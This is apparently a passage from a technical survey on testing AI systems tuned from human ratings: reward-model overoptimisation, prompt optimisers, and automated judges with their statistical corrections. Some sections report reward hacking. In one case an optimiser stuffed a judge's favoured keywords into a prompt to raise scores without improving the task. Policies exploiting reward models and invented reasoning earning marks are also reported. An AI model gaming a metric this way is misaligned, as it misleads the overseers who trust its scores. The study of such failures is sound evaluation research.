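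With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two in this experiment. The square root had a statistically significant advantage over plain log M only with the larger proxies and noiseless labels. When the researchers added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, √log M still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

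Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The researchers also chose the best n using gold scores on the same 128 prompts that they report. This reuse of data probably has little effect, because scores for neighbouring values of n rise and fall together. A developer without a gold model could not find the best n at all. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they list tests with real people and trained policies as future work.

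The formula therefore doesn't give developers a safe value for K. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit measured with one method doesn't apply to the other. Developers still need an independent evaluator to find out when quality stops rising.

### Choosing an evaluator

Developers have four main options, which differ in cost and in how much they share with the reward model that trained the policy.

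| Evaluator | Cost | Independence from the reward model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reward model | One more training run, and half the labels | Low if it shares data, raters or a base model | Errors that both models learned |
| Gold model | Low per answer, once trained | Moderate in real use; in experiments, it also labels the proxy's data | Its own errors, and any gap between its scores and human judgement |
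| New human comparisons | High, and repeated for every snapshot | High for errors in the model, low for errors in the raters | Faults that raters cannot see |
| Task outcomes | Low with an answer key, high if developers must wait for results | Usually the highest | Qualities that the outcome does not record |

A second reward model is useful for detecting problems. If its score falls while the first model's score keeps rising, something has gone wrong, but continued agreement is weak evidence that there is no problem. Averaging scores from more reward models makes exploitation harder, although *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that such ensembles don't remove every blind spot.

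A large gold model can have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using two kinds of automated judge as reward models. One kind reasoned before giving a verdict, and the other answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

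This apparently strong evidence against choosing a reward model by held-out accuracy depends on the gold model, which was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit and also answered directly. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated snapshot opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare stories from the two groups of policies, it chose those the gold model had rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

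New human comparisons remove the reward model from the evaluation and test most directly whether people like the policy's answers. But they can't correct for raters who are misled. For instance, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that did not work.

Where an answer key exists, evaluators can measure task outcomes instead of relying on opinion. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged whether each of the 25,600 answers that a policy gave during training was correct, using a key that the reward model had never seen. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, which is good evidence that the policy had not learned to exploit the reward model. Frick and colleagues use answer keys to test a reward model before anyone trains a policy against it. They take 32 answers to each question, let the reward model choose among more and more of them,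 and check whether its choices are correct. On a coding benchmark, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of options grew, which is an early sign of overoptimisation that takes little compute to detect.

An answer key misses faults it doesn't check for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a guess with invented reasoning can earn the same mark as a valid proof. The help desk could record whether customers had to write in again about the same problem, but that would not show whether the assistant had been rude, and some customers give up without writing again even though their problem is unsolved.

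Any of these evaluators loses some of its independence when developers use it to guide training. A team that keeps the snapshot with the highest score from a second reward model is using that model as a validation set, and the winning score is likely to be too high. The team can still use the second model to decide when to stop, as long as people then compare the chosen snapshot with the starting model on new prompts. The team can also use those votes in the next round of training, as Bai and colleagues did, but it will need new votes to evaluate the resulting policy.

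## Testing prompts written from feedback

When developers use ratings to tune a prompt instead of a model's weights, anyone can read the result. But the prompt may contain answers to the questions used to tune it, or the developers may have picked it because it scored well by chance on a small validation set.

### How feedback becomes a prompt

An automatic prompt optimiser has a language model do what developers otherwise do by hand: read the failing answers and rewrite the prompt. One well-known optimiser is GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works roughly like this:

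1. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of training tasks and records what the system does, including its reasoning and its use of tools.
2. It collects scores and comments on the results. Ratings enter here for the first time, as material for the rewrite.
3. It passes all this to a language model called the reflector, which looks for the causes of the failures and proposes a new version of the prompt.
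4. It runs the new version on the validation tasks and collects scores. Ratings enter a second time here, to decide which versions stay in the search.
5. It returns to step 1 with one of the surviving versions. When the budget runs out, the developer takes the version with the best average validation score, so the same validation ratings also choose the winner.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 4. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) explains that GEPA keeps a prompt if it does better than the others on at least one validation example, even if its average score is lower. This preserves variety, because one prompt may handle refunds well while another handles deliveries, and GEPA can combine them. However, a prompt can also stay in the search because of one lucky score.

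A gain can fail to carry over to new questions for two reasons. First, the reflector may copy answers into the prompt. If a training question concerns a smashed kettle, for example, it may add the correct reply to that customer, which helps nobody else. Second, the prompt may have been selected because it scored well by luck, the same effect that inflated the score of the best of the help desk's 20 prompts. A developer can often spot copied answers by reading the prompt, but can't detect lucky selection that way. Testing on new questions reveals both problems, unless the copied answers happen to fit those questions.

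### An answer key that earned nothing

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these two causes apart. They used GEPA to tune an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. The agent has one prompt for planning and writing the report and another for searching.

Each report received a reward between 0 and 1. A report with a wrong answer received 0. One with a right answer received up to 0.25 for links that worked, 0.30 for relevant sources, 0.30 for sources that supported the specific claims and 0.15 for correct numbering. Automated judges assessed relevance and support, and decided whether the answer was right in close cases. Fixed rules checked the rest. The reward used no human ratings, so the experiment is evidence about what optimisers do with feedback in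 general.

Questions about the same article could share answers, so Lumer and colleagues assigned all the tasks from an article to the same set. They used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, and no topic appeared in more than one set. GEPA could run the agent up to 240 times. It produced six new versions of the prompt, and scoring those and the original on the validation tasks took 168 of the runs.

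The winning version raised the average validation reward from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, it raised the reward from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Reporting the validation gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6. The improvement was still real, with 287 test tasks scoring higher, 147 lower and 66 the same. Two more searches with different random seeds produced test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. In all three searches, the validation gain exceeded the test gain, by 0.034 to 0.160.

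The winning prompts contained answers to training questions, but Lumer and colleagues concluded that these answers did not increase the reward. Together the prompts had grown from 1,069 words to 3,611, and nearly half of those words belonged to an answer key that listed training questions with their answers and sources, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". To test the key's effect, they scored the original and winning prompts on the 24 training questions, where the key should have helped most. The winning prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on the test tasks. On 96 new questions they wrote about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics whose answers appeared in the key and 0.154 for the others. They attributed most of the gap between validation and test scores to lucky selection.

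Their direct test of the key is weaker than it sounds. Judging by how much the gains varied across the test tasks, an average gain over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so the true gain on the training questions could be between about −0.04 and 0.22. The key also had little to add, because the original prompt already got 92% of those answers right.

The data split is simpler evidence for the researchers' conclusion about selection. The validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, so copied training answers could hardly have raised the validation score. Choosing the best of seven versions on 24 tasks, with judges whose verdicts vary, is a much more likely cause.

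Lumer and colleagues also varied the feedback. Normally the reflector received separate comments on each part of the reward, including the judges' reasons for marking down the weakest citations. When they reduced all this to a single score, the average gain on 120 held-out tasks fell from 0.075 to −0.021. But each average covers only two searches. One of the single-score searches found no version worth accepting, so the negative average comes from the other, which lost about 0.04 and could easily have done so by chance. The result is good evidence that a single score gave the reflector too little information, but weak evidence that it makes prompts worse. For the help desk, it suggests asking raters to explain what was wrong with an answer instead of only rejecting it.

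A few rules captured much of what the optimiser found. The researchers removed the answer key and kept instructions such as putting the answer first, attaching one claim to each citation and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 held-out tasks, the short prompt gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. The sample was too small to show that the full prompt was better than the short one, or that the short one was better than the original.

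The 500 test tasks avoided data reuse, but the judges that had guided the search also scored the test. To check those judges, one of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing their verdicts and agreed with them about 80% of the time. The team also rescored 12 held-out tasks with a model from another company. The gain was 0.129 with this outside judge and 0.069 with the original ones. Both checks are reassuring, though 12 tasks are too few to establish much.

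### What an average gain hides

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared results on the same questions before and after optimisation. A recovery is a question that the system got wrong with the old prompt and right with the new one. A regression is the reverse. With R recoveries and G regressions,

$$\text{net change} = R - G \qquad \text{churn} = R + G$$

One task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. On 49 test questions, the original prompt got 35 right and the optimised prompt got 34. The optimised prompt corrected 8 of the original's wrong answers but missed 9 questions the original had got right, so the result changed on more than a third of the questions.

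Churn matters to users because a regression breaks something they relied on. It also limits how precisely a test can compare two prompts. If the new prompt is no better than the old one, each changed question is equally likely to be a recovery or a regression, and the net change has a standard error of $\sqrt{R+G}$ questions. For the hearsay test this is about 4 questions, or 8 percentage points, so a loss of one question could easily be chance. On a task about removing private details from requests, another optimised prompt had 10 recoveries and no regressions among 38 questions. This net gain is more than three standard errors, which is clear evidence of improvement.

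Some of the changes in results after a prompt edit are noise. When Mitra and Mahmud ran one unchanged prompt twice on 42 questions, one result changed, whereas an edited prompt changed ten results on the same questions. The noise would be greater with human raters.

Researchers optimised prompts for two models on five benchmarks, using up to three rounds of rewriting, and produced 17 edited prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions. From the second round, the optimiser received validation questions as well as training questions, so the validation gains reflect both direct fitting and selection.

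Twelve of the prompts improved on validation, but three of those did worse on the test. The test sets held only 30 to 66 questions, though, and each of the three dropped by only one question. Ten further runs on the hearsay task are more worrying. In one group of five runs, average validation accuracy rose by 4.8 points while average test accuracy fell by 5.3, and in the other group validation rose by 2.4 points while test fell by 5.7. However, all ten runs began from the same first rewrite and used the same 49 test questions, so their results are not independent.

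Mitra and Mahmud also tried giving the optimiser the test questions. In a separate experiment with 64 hearsay questions, the original prompt got 68.8% right. Optimising it without the test questions raised this to 73.4%, and optimising it with them raised it to 95.3%. They ran each method only once, but the difference between the two optimised prompts is 14 questions out of 64.

Test answers can therefore help an optimiser a great deal, even though Lumer and colleagues' answer key apparently did not help. Their agent could already find most of the answers by searching. The hearsay prompt initially got 20 of 64 answers wrong, which left plenty of room for rules that fitted those particular cases. Searching the prompt for copied text may not reveal such rules. In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud checked 19 prompts for runs of eight words shared with the benchmark. They found only stock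 phrases, in three of the prompts, but the check would have missed paraphrases.

### Choosing with too few examples

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) shows that a small validation set can fail to distinguish between prompts that perform differently on new examples. Ji optimised the prompts of three AI agents that debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Two of the optimised configurations each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but on 120 held-out examples one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%. The original configuration scored 53.3%.

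Even the better configuration's gain of 5.8 points is uncertain. The gain has a p-value of 0.016 on its own, but the configuration was the best of seven alternatives, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.11. Ji also found that repeated runs of the original prompts differed by about 3.3 points. On a second set of 120 examples, the gain was 5.0 points, which is better evidence than the first result.

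Small test sets cause the same difficulty. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review and similar work. On the largest set of cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is a net two cases, and rerunning an unchanged system typically moved the result by up to one case, though Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and Wahi acknowledges that they could reveal little beyond gross failure.

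This problem predates automatic optimisers. Around 2020, researchers found that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, which they called few-shot learning. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. They instead chose prompts using only the handful of examples that the method was supposed to need. They tried both cross-validation and minimum description length, which favours the prompt under which the labels take the fewest bits to encode.

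Both methods picked prompts that were only slightly better than random choices and much worse than those picked with held-out examples. Using the same approach to choose training settings for another few-shot method lowered performance by 2–10% across eight tasks, and the chosen models often did much worse than randomly chosen ones. Current models follow instructions far better, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. But a team that says it wrote a prompt from 20 ratings should still also count the ratings it used to choose that prompt.

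### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

In one of Wahi's systems, an agent decided whether a contract clause broke company policy and gave its reasons. An automated judge then compared those reasons with a human reviewer's explanation. The optimiser found that the judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and it rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed introduction full of them. The judge's pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

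The size of the rise is less certain than the decimals suggest. Most of Wahi's compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases, but a single set would need at least 65 to produce both percentages, so they may not cover the same cases. The unchanged precision is the important evidence, because the keywords could not affect the measure it came from.

The problem here is measure reuse, not copied answers or lucky selection. The higher pass rate would probably have appeared again on new contracts, because the judge would have scored the same words highly there too. Wahi adds in a later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), that changing only the evaluator is not enough either. A second evaluator can expose such a shortcut, but it may miss memorisation if it scores the old cases.

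Optimisers also follow feedback that is wrong. In another of Wahi's systems, a software fault reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions. One contract lacked compulsory tax clauses, but the faulty label marked it as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission and lost marks for it, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Scores on that data rose while the agent became worse at its job. An error that would distort one number in an ordinary evaluation can, in prompt tuning, become a rule that affects every later answer.

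### How much a prompt can overfit

Despite these failures, prompts often overfit less than one might expect, given how freely developers edit them. Learning theory offers a partial explanation. Take a single prompt that someone fixed before collecting any data. By a standard inequality, the probability that its error rate on n examples is at least ε below its true error rate is no more than $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If there are N possible prompts, the probability that any of them is this lucky is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

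$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, however the developer searched, because it covers every prompt the search could have returned. A vocabulary of V tokens allows $V^L$ prompts of length L, so log N is L log V. There are relatively few short prompts, which limits how much they can overfit.

Most of those prompts are gibberish that nobody would write. The bound can account for this by using a smaller margin for chance for likely prompts and a larger one for unlikely prompts. A language model assigns each prompt a probability P, and log(1/P) replaces log N. A natural sentence has a much higher probability than a random string of the same length, so its bound is tighter. The developer must fix these probabilities without using the data used to measure the error.

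Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied a bound of this kind to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short written descriptions. They tested descriptions that people wrote and others that a program built word by word to reduce training error. When they randomly changed some of the training labels, accuracy fell on both the training and test images. The search could not find descriptions that fitted the false labels, although large neural networks can usually memorise such labels.

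In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) looked for useful bounds with much less data. They used 150 to 300 examples to optimise prompts that asked a language model whether an online comment was hate speech. To calculate the probability of each prompt, they first gave their language model a sentence describing the task. This makes sensible prompts for that task more probable, which tightens the bounds. Most of their searches minimised the bound rather than the training error alone, and this favours short, natural wording.

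| Study | Task and prompt | Training error | Test error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akinwande and colleagues | ImageNet, written by people | 24.3% | 25.6% | 31.9% |
| Akinwande and colleagues | CIFAR-10, built by search | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Akinwande and colleagues | CIFAR-10, built by search from 20 images per class | 2.0% | 13.8% | 63.4% |
| Madras and colleagues | Hate speech, "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
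| Madras and colleagues | Hate speech, long prompt tuned for accuracy | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |

With tens of thousands of images or more, the bounds come within a few points of the test error. With only 200 images, the bound is 63.4%, and the search did overfit, since the test error was nearly 12 points above the training error. The help desk's data are closer to the 200-image case.

The two hate speech prompts show the effect of length. The long one listed several characteristics that hate speech might target. It had the lowest training error of all the prompts in the study, but its bound was above 100% and therefore useless. The bound was this high partly because the long prompt was scored on fewer examples. With equal numbers, it would be about 95%. The short prompt had a lower test error, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that shorter prompts work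 better.

These bounds offer no protection for a 200-token help desk prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 300 marks, the formula allows the measured error to be too low by 190 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a language model gave each token a probability of one in 20 on average, the allowance would still be 100 points. If only ten such tokens were edited and the rest of the prompt was fixed in advance, the allowance would be 23 points. Marks on 100 fresh questions would estimate the approval rate to within about 9 points, however long the prompt is.

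The theory gives a reason to prefer short, general instructions when two prompts score about equally well. Limiting the number of edits is a cruder way to keep instructions short and general because, as Wahi notes, one edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a lot of copied information. The bounds also address only data reuse. A short, natural instruction to use words that a judge favours would have a tight bound on how often the judge rejects its answers, without making those answers any better.

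### A protocol for the help desk

Suppose the help desk starts again with its 400 questions and marked answers. Future customers will ask about the same products and policies, so the team doesn't need to keep whole topics apart as Lumer and colleagues did. It could proceed as follows:

1. Put about 200 questions in a training set, 100 in a validation set and 100 in a sealed test set, with each group of near-identical questions in only one set.
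2. Ask the raters to explain their marks on the training answers, and check any mark that contradicts company policy before anyone turns it into an instruction.
3. Decide how many new versions to write, for example five. The writer or optimiser sees only the training questions and comments.
4. Have someone else read each version and remove anything that answers a single customer instead of stating a rule. The refund deadline belongs in the prompt, but the reply about the smashed kettle does not.
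5. Have the raters mark the answers from the old prompt and all five new ones on the validation questions, which takes 600 marks. Choose the version with the best score, or the shorter one if two are close.
6. Open the test set once. Run the old and new prompts on all 100 questions and have new raters mark both answers to each question, in random order and without knowing which prompt produced which.
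7. Check the same answers in a way that played no part in the tuning, such as comparing every stated price and deadline with the company's published policy.

If the new prompt has 17 recoveries and 9 regressions in step 6, its approval rate has risen by 8 points. The standard error is about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 18. The new prompt is probably better, so the team could reasonably adopt it, but they shouldn't tell customers that answers have improved by 8 points. With the same proportions of recoveries and regressions on 400 test questions, the interval would run from about 3 to 13.

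If the team uses the nine regressions to edit the prompt again, it will need a new test set.

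## Automated judges fitted to human ratings

Asking people to mark every new batch of answers is slow, so many teams use their human ratings to build an automated judge and let the judge do most of the marking. The process usually has four steps:

1. People mark a sample of the system's answers.
2. Developers adjust the judge until its verdicts match those marks, by rewriting its prompt, adding marked examples or training its weights.
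3. They report how often the judge agrees with people.
4. They use the judge to compare versions of the system, keep the version it scores highest, and report that score.

This process can become circular in two places. In step 3, developers may measure agreement on the same marks they used in step 2. This is data reuse, which they can fix by using fresh marks. In step 4, the same judge guides the changes and scores the result. This measure reuse remains even if the judge scores answers to new questions.

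### Agreement on the labels that tuned the judge

EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automated checks for things like length or tone, shows how easily the first kind of circularity arises. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A language model writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a judge, while the user marks a few outputs good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks and displays a "report card" showing how well they match. This can expose a useless check, but it will tend to overstate how well the checks match the user's opinion of other outputs, because EvalGen selected the checks for matching the marked ones.

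Suppose the help desk writes 20 judge prompts, each of which would agree with the raters on 80% of answers in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 marked answers. The best prompt would appear to agree on about 87% of them if the prompts' errors were independent, or about 85% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

This error takes less work to avoid when tuning a judge than when tuning the assistant. Each new assistant prompt produces new answers that people have to rate, but existing ratings can be used to test any number of judges. The team only has to keep some rated answers out of the judge's tuning and test the judge on them after choosing it.

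Even an accurate agreement rate can hide serious faults in a judge, because it combines two kinds of error. A judge's sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most of them passed more than 96% of the correct outputs but typically failed less than 25% of the incorrect ones. If 90% of the help desk's answers were acceptable, a judge with those two rates would agree with people 89% of the time, slightly less than the 90% for a judge that passed every answer.

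Developers often choose judges by how well they rank answers, but a judge that ranks well can also misstate how many answers people would accept. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. Every configuration ordered pairs of responses better than chance, though the best judge with nearly complete results got 65.8% of pairs right, only slightly more than the 64.3% for a simple program based on word frequencies. On the same set of responses, workers accepted 61.1%, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. In a simulation, choosing the judge with the best ordering led to an average error of 10.5 points in the acceptance rate on other tasks. Choosing the judge whose acceptance rate was closest to the workers' cut the error to 5.8 points. A team that plans to report an acceptance rate should therefore check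 the judge's rate against human ratings.

### One judge that improves and scores

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a system contains the judge that scores it. The researchers used the top 60 entries in a 2024 competition at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Human assessors and an automated judge called UMBRELA had both graded the relevance of retrieved documents. The researchers reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new lists once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the human ones. Their measure, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents come first.

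Human ratings and the judge's scores differed on which of two systems was better in about 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% afterwards. Among the top 20 systems, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was only 0.44, which corresponds to disagreement on about 28% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people.

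The reordering did improve the results by human assessment, so the judge was a useful component. Dietz and colleagues encourage developers to use it this way, as long as they evaluate the system with something else.

The experiment is an extreme case, because the researchers sorted the documents by the same grades they later used for scoring. That made a nearly perfect score almost inevitable. Some of the extra disagreement may also have arisen because all 60 systems now shared a component and were closer in quality, so small errors could swap their order. But the problem also seems to occur outside simulations. One of the original entries already included a language-model evaluator, and it scored 0.81 when UMBRELA graded it and 0.63 when people did. The contract-review prompt that copied its judge's vocabulary is a similar case.

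A judge can also influence a system through the system's training data, if developers use the same language model to write example answers and to grade the trained system. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting "student" models against one another on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

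The researchers calculated a leakage score for each pair of judges. The score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, if each judge gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, the score would be 20%.

The scores ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%, averaged over the two benchmarks. Using the same model twice did not always cause bias, since both scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero. All the large scores involved Gemini 1.5. Li and colleagues then varied the link between judge and writer, using Mistral students and starting from the pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5:

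| Link between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in one series | 8.9% |
| Different series in one family | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the student received the judge's preferences. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When the student only saw four of the large models' answers in its prompt, the score was −2.7%.

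Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were generally no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer would not reveal the bias.

The main experiment shows that each judge favoured its own student more than the other judge did, but because it included no human ratings, it doesn't show which judge was closer to human opinion. In a smaller test with human labels, GPT-4's mistakes favoured models trained on its answers by 17.8 points. Adjusting its verdicts with a held-out set reduced this bias to 7.3 points, which is still larger than many reported improvements.

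### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If developers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's raw one. The judge passes some answers correctly and others by mistake:

$$\text{raw rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

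$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{raw rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the help desk's judge passes 40% of the assistant's answers and, on held-out marks, has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.10 / 0.60, which is about 17%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 167 are acceptable, and the judge passes 150 of them. It also passes 250 of the 833 unacceptable ones, for a total of 400.

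If the team had measured the judge on the labels used to tune it, it might have found a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The same formula would then give 0.30 / 0.85, or about 35%. Reusing the tuning labels would double the assistant's apparent quality, even with the right correction.

The corrected rate is only as certain as the error rates behind it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that counts uncertainty from both the answers being tested and the human-labelled calibration answers used to measure the judge. It is based on this variance:

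$$\text{variance} = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

p is the raw rate on n test answers, and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity $q_0$ is estimated from $m_0$ calibration answers that people rejected, and the sensitivity $q_1$ from $m_1$ that they accepted. When the judge is poor, the denominator is small, which makes all three terms larger.

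If the help desk has the judge mark 1,000 answers and calibrates it on 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable ones, the 95% interval is about 1% to 29%. (Lee and colleagues' full method includes small adjustments for limited samples.) An ordinary interval around the raw rate would be 37% to 43%, which misses the true value. Having the judge mark more answers would hardly help, because about 86% of the variance comes from the 200 calibration labels.

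Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates and sample sizes. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary intervals almost never contained it, except when the true rate was near 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

The method can't detect when developers have tuned the judge to the calibration labels. With the flattering values, the help desk's interval would run from about 29% to 41%, which excludes 17% and is less than half as wide as the honest interval. The team would then place more confidence in a less accurate estimate.

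The team may also not need the judge at all. If people marked a random sample of 200 of the assistant's answers, those marks alone would put the pass rate at 17%, give or take 5 points. Using the same marks to calibrate the judge and then applying the formula would widen the margin to about 11 points. Lee and colleagues found that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before its corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. One judge was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they suggest is an easier task.

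### Fitting and correcting a judge with the same labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many automated verdicts with a few human ones. It takes the judge's average on a large set of unmarked answers and adds the average gap between people and the judge on marked answers:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average judge verdict (unmarked)} + \text{average of (human mark} - \text{judge verdict) (marked)}$$

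If the judge passes 40% of the unmarked answers, and on the marked ones it passes 40% while people pass 17%, the gap is −23 points and the estimate is 17%. A later version, PPI++, weights the judge's verdicts to make the estimate as precise as possible. The weight falls towards zero for a useless judge, which leaves an estimate based on the human marks alone. With 200 random marks and plenty of unmarked answers, the help desk's margin would be about 6.4 points with the judge at full weight and 4.6 with the best weight, a small improvement on the 5.2 from the marks alone.

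The method assumes that the gap is the same on marked and unmarked answers, which may not be true if they come from different sources. Suppose the marked answers came from an easier batch, and people accepted half of them. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 would pass 60% of that batch, so the gap would be only −10 points. Adding this to the raw rate of 40% would give 30%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 17%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both sets.

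Both methods seem to require separate labels for fitting the judge and correcting it. If developers use the same labels for both, the correction can be zero. As *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) points out, if a predictor reproduces its training labels exactly, the average gap between its predictions and those labels is zero, so the estimate is the predictor's own average. The correction can also be zero when the predictor gets some labels wrong. Lyu and Thompson adjusted judges' scores with a method that always preserves the average of the human ratings, so the correction was necessarily zero whenever they measured it on the same ratings.

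Cross-fitting avoids this without setting labels aside permanently. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label both to fit the predictor and to correct it, but never for both purposes at once. With 400 marked answers and 10,000 unmarked ones from the same assistant, the help desk would:

1. Divide the marked answers into ten folds of 40.
2. Fit ten judges, each on the marks in nine folds.
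3. Have all ten judges score the 10,000 unmarked answers and average the scores.
4. For each marked answer, take the score from the judge that was fitted without it and subtract that score from the human mark.
5. Add the average of these 400 differences to the average from step 3.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\bar{f} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f_{(-i)}(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average from step 3, $y_i$ is the human mark on $x_i$, one of the n marked answers, and $f_{(-i)}$ is the judge fitted without the fold that contains that answer. Each judge has seen neither the marks in its own fold nor any marks on the 10,000 answers. Its average error should therefore be the same on both, and the second term cancels the error in the first. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this separation as "preventing label reuse". Zrnic and Candès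 found that cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than using some of the labels only for fitting and the rest only for correction. They also found that the intervals varied less from one random split to another.

Cross-fitting a judge, unlike cross-validating an assistant's prompt, gives an estimate for the actual assistant, because only the judge changes from fold to fold. That estimate applies only to the version of the assistant that wrote the marked and unmarked answers. If the team uses the 400 marks to write a new assistant prompt, it needs marks on the new prompt's answers. The folds need the same precautions as in cross-validation.

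### When a correction makes the comparison worse

Developers usually want to compare two systems, and it is tempting to measure the judge's errors once and apply the same correction to both. When they subtract one corrected rate from the other, most of the Rogan–Gladen formula cancels:

$$\text{corrected gap} = \frac{\text{raw gap}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the judge is imperfect but better than guessing, applying the same correction to both systems therefore enlarges the raw gap between them without changing its direction. If the raw gap favors the wrong system because the judge makes more mistakes on one system's answers, the correction makes the error bigger.

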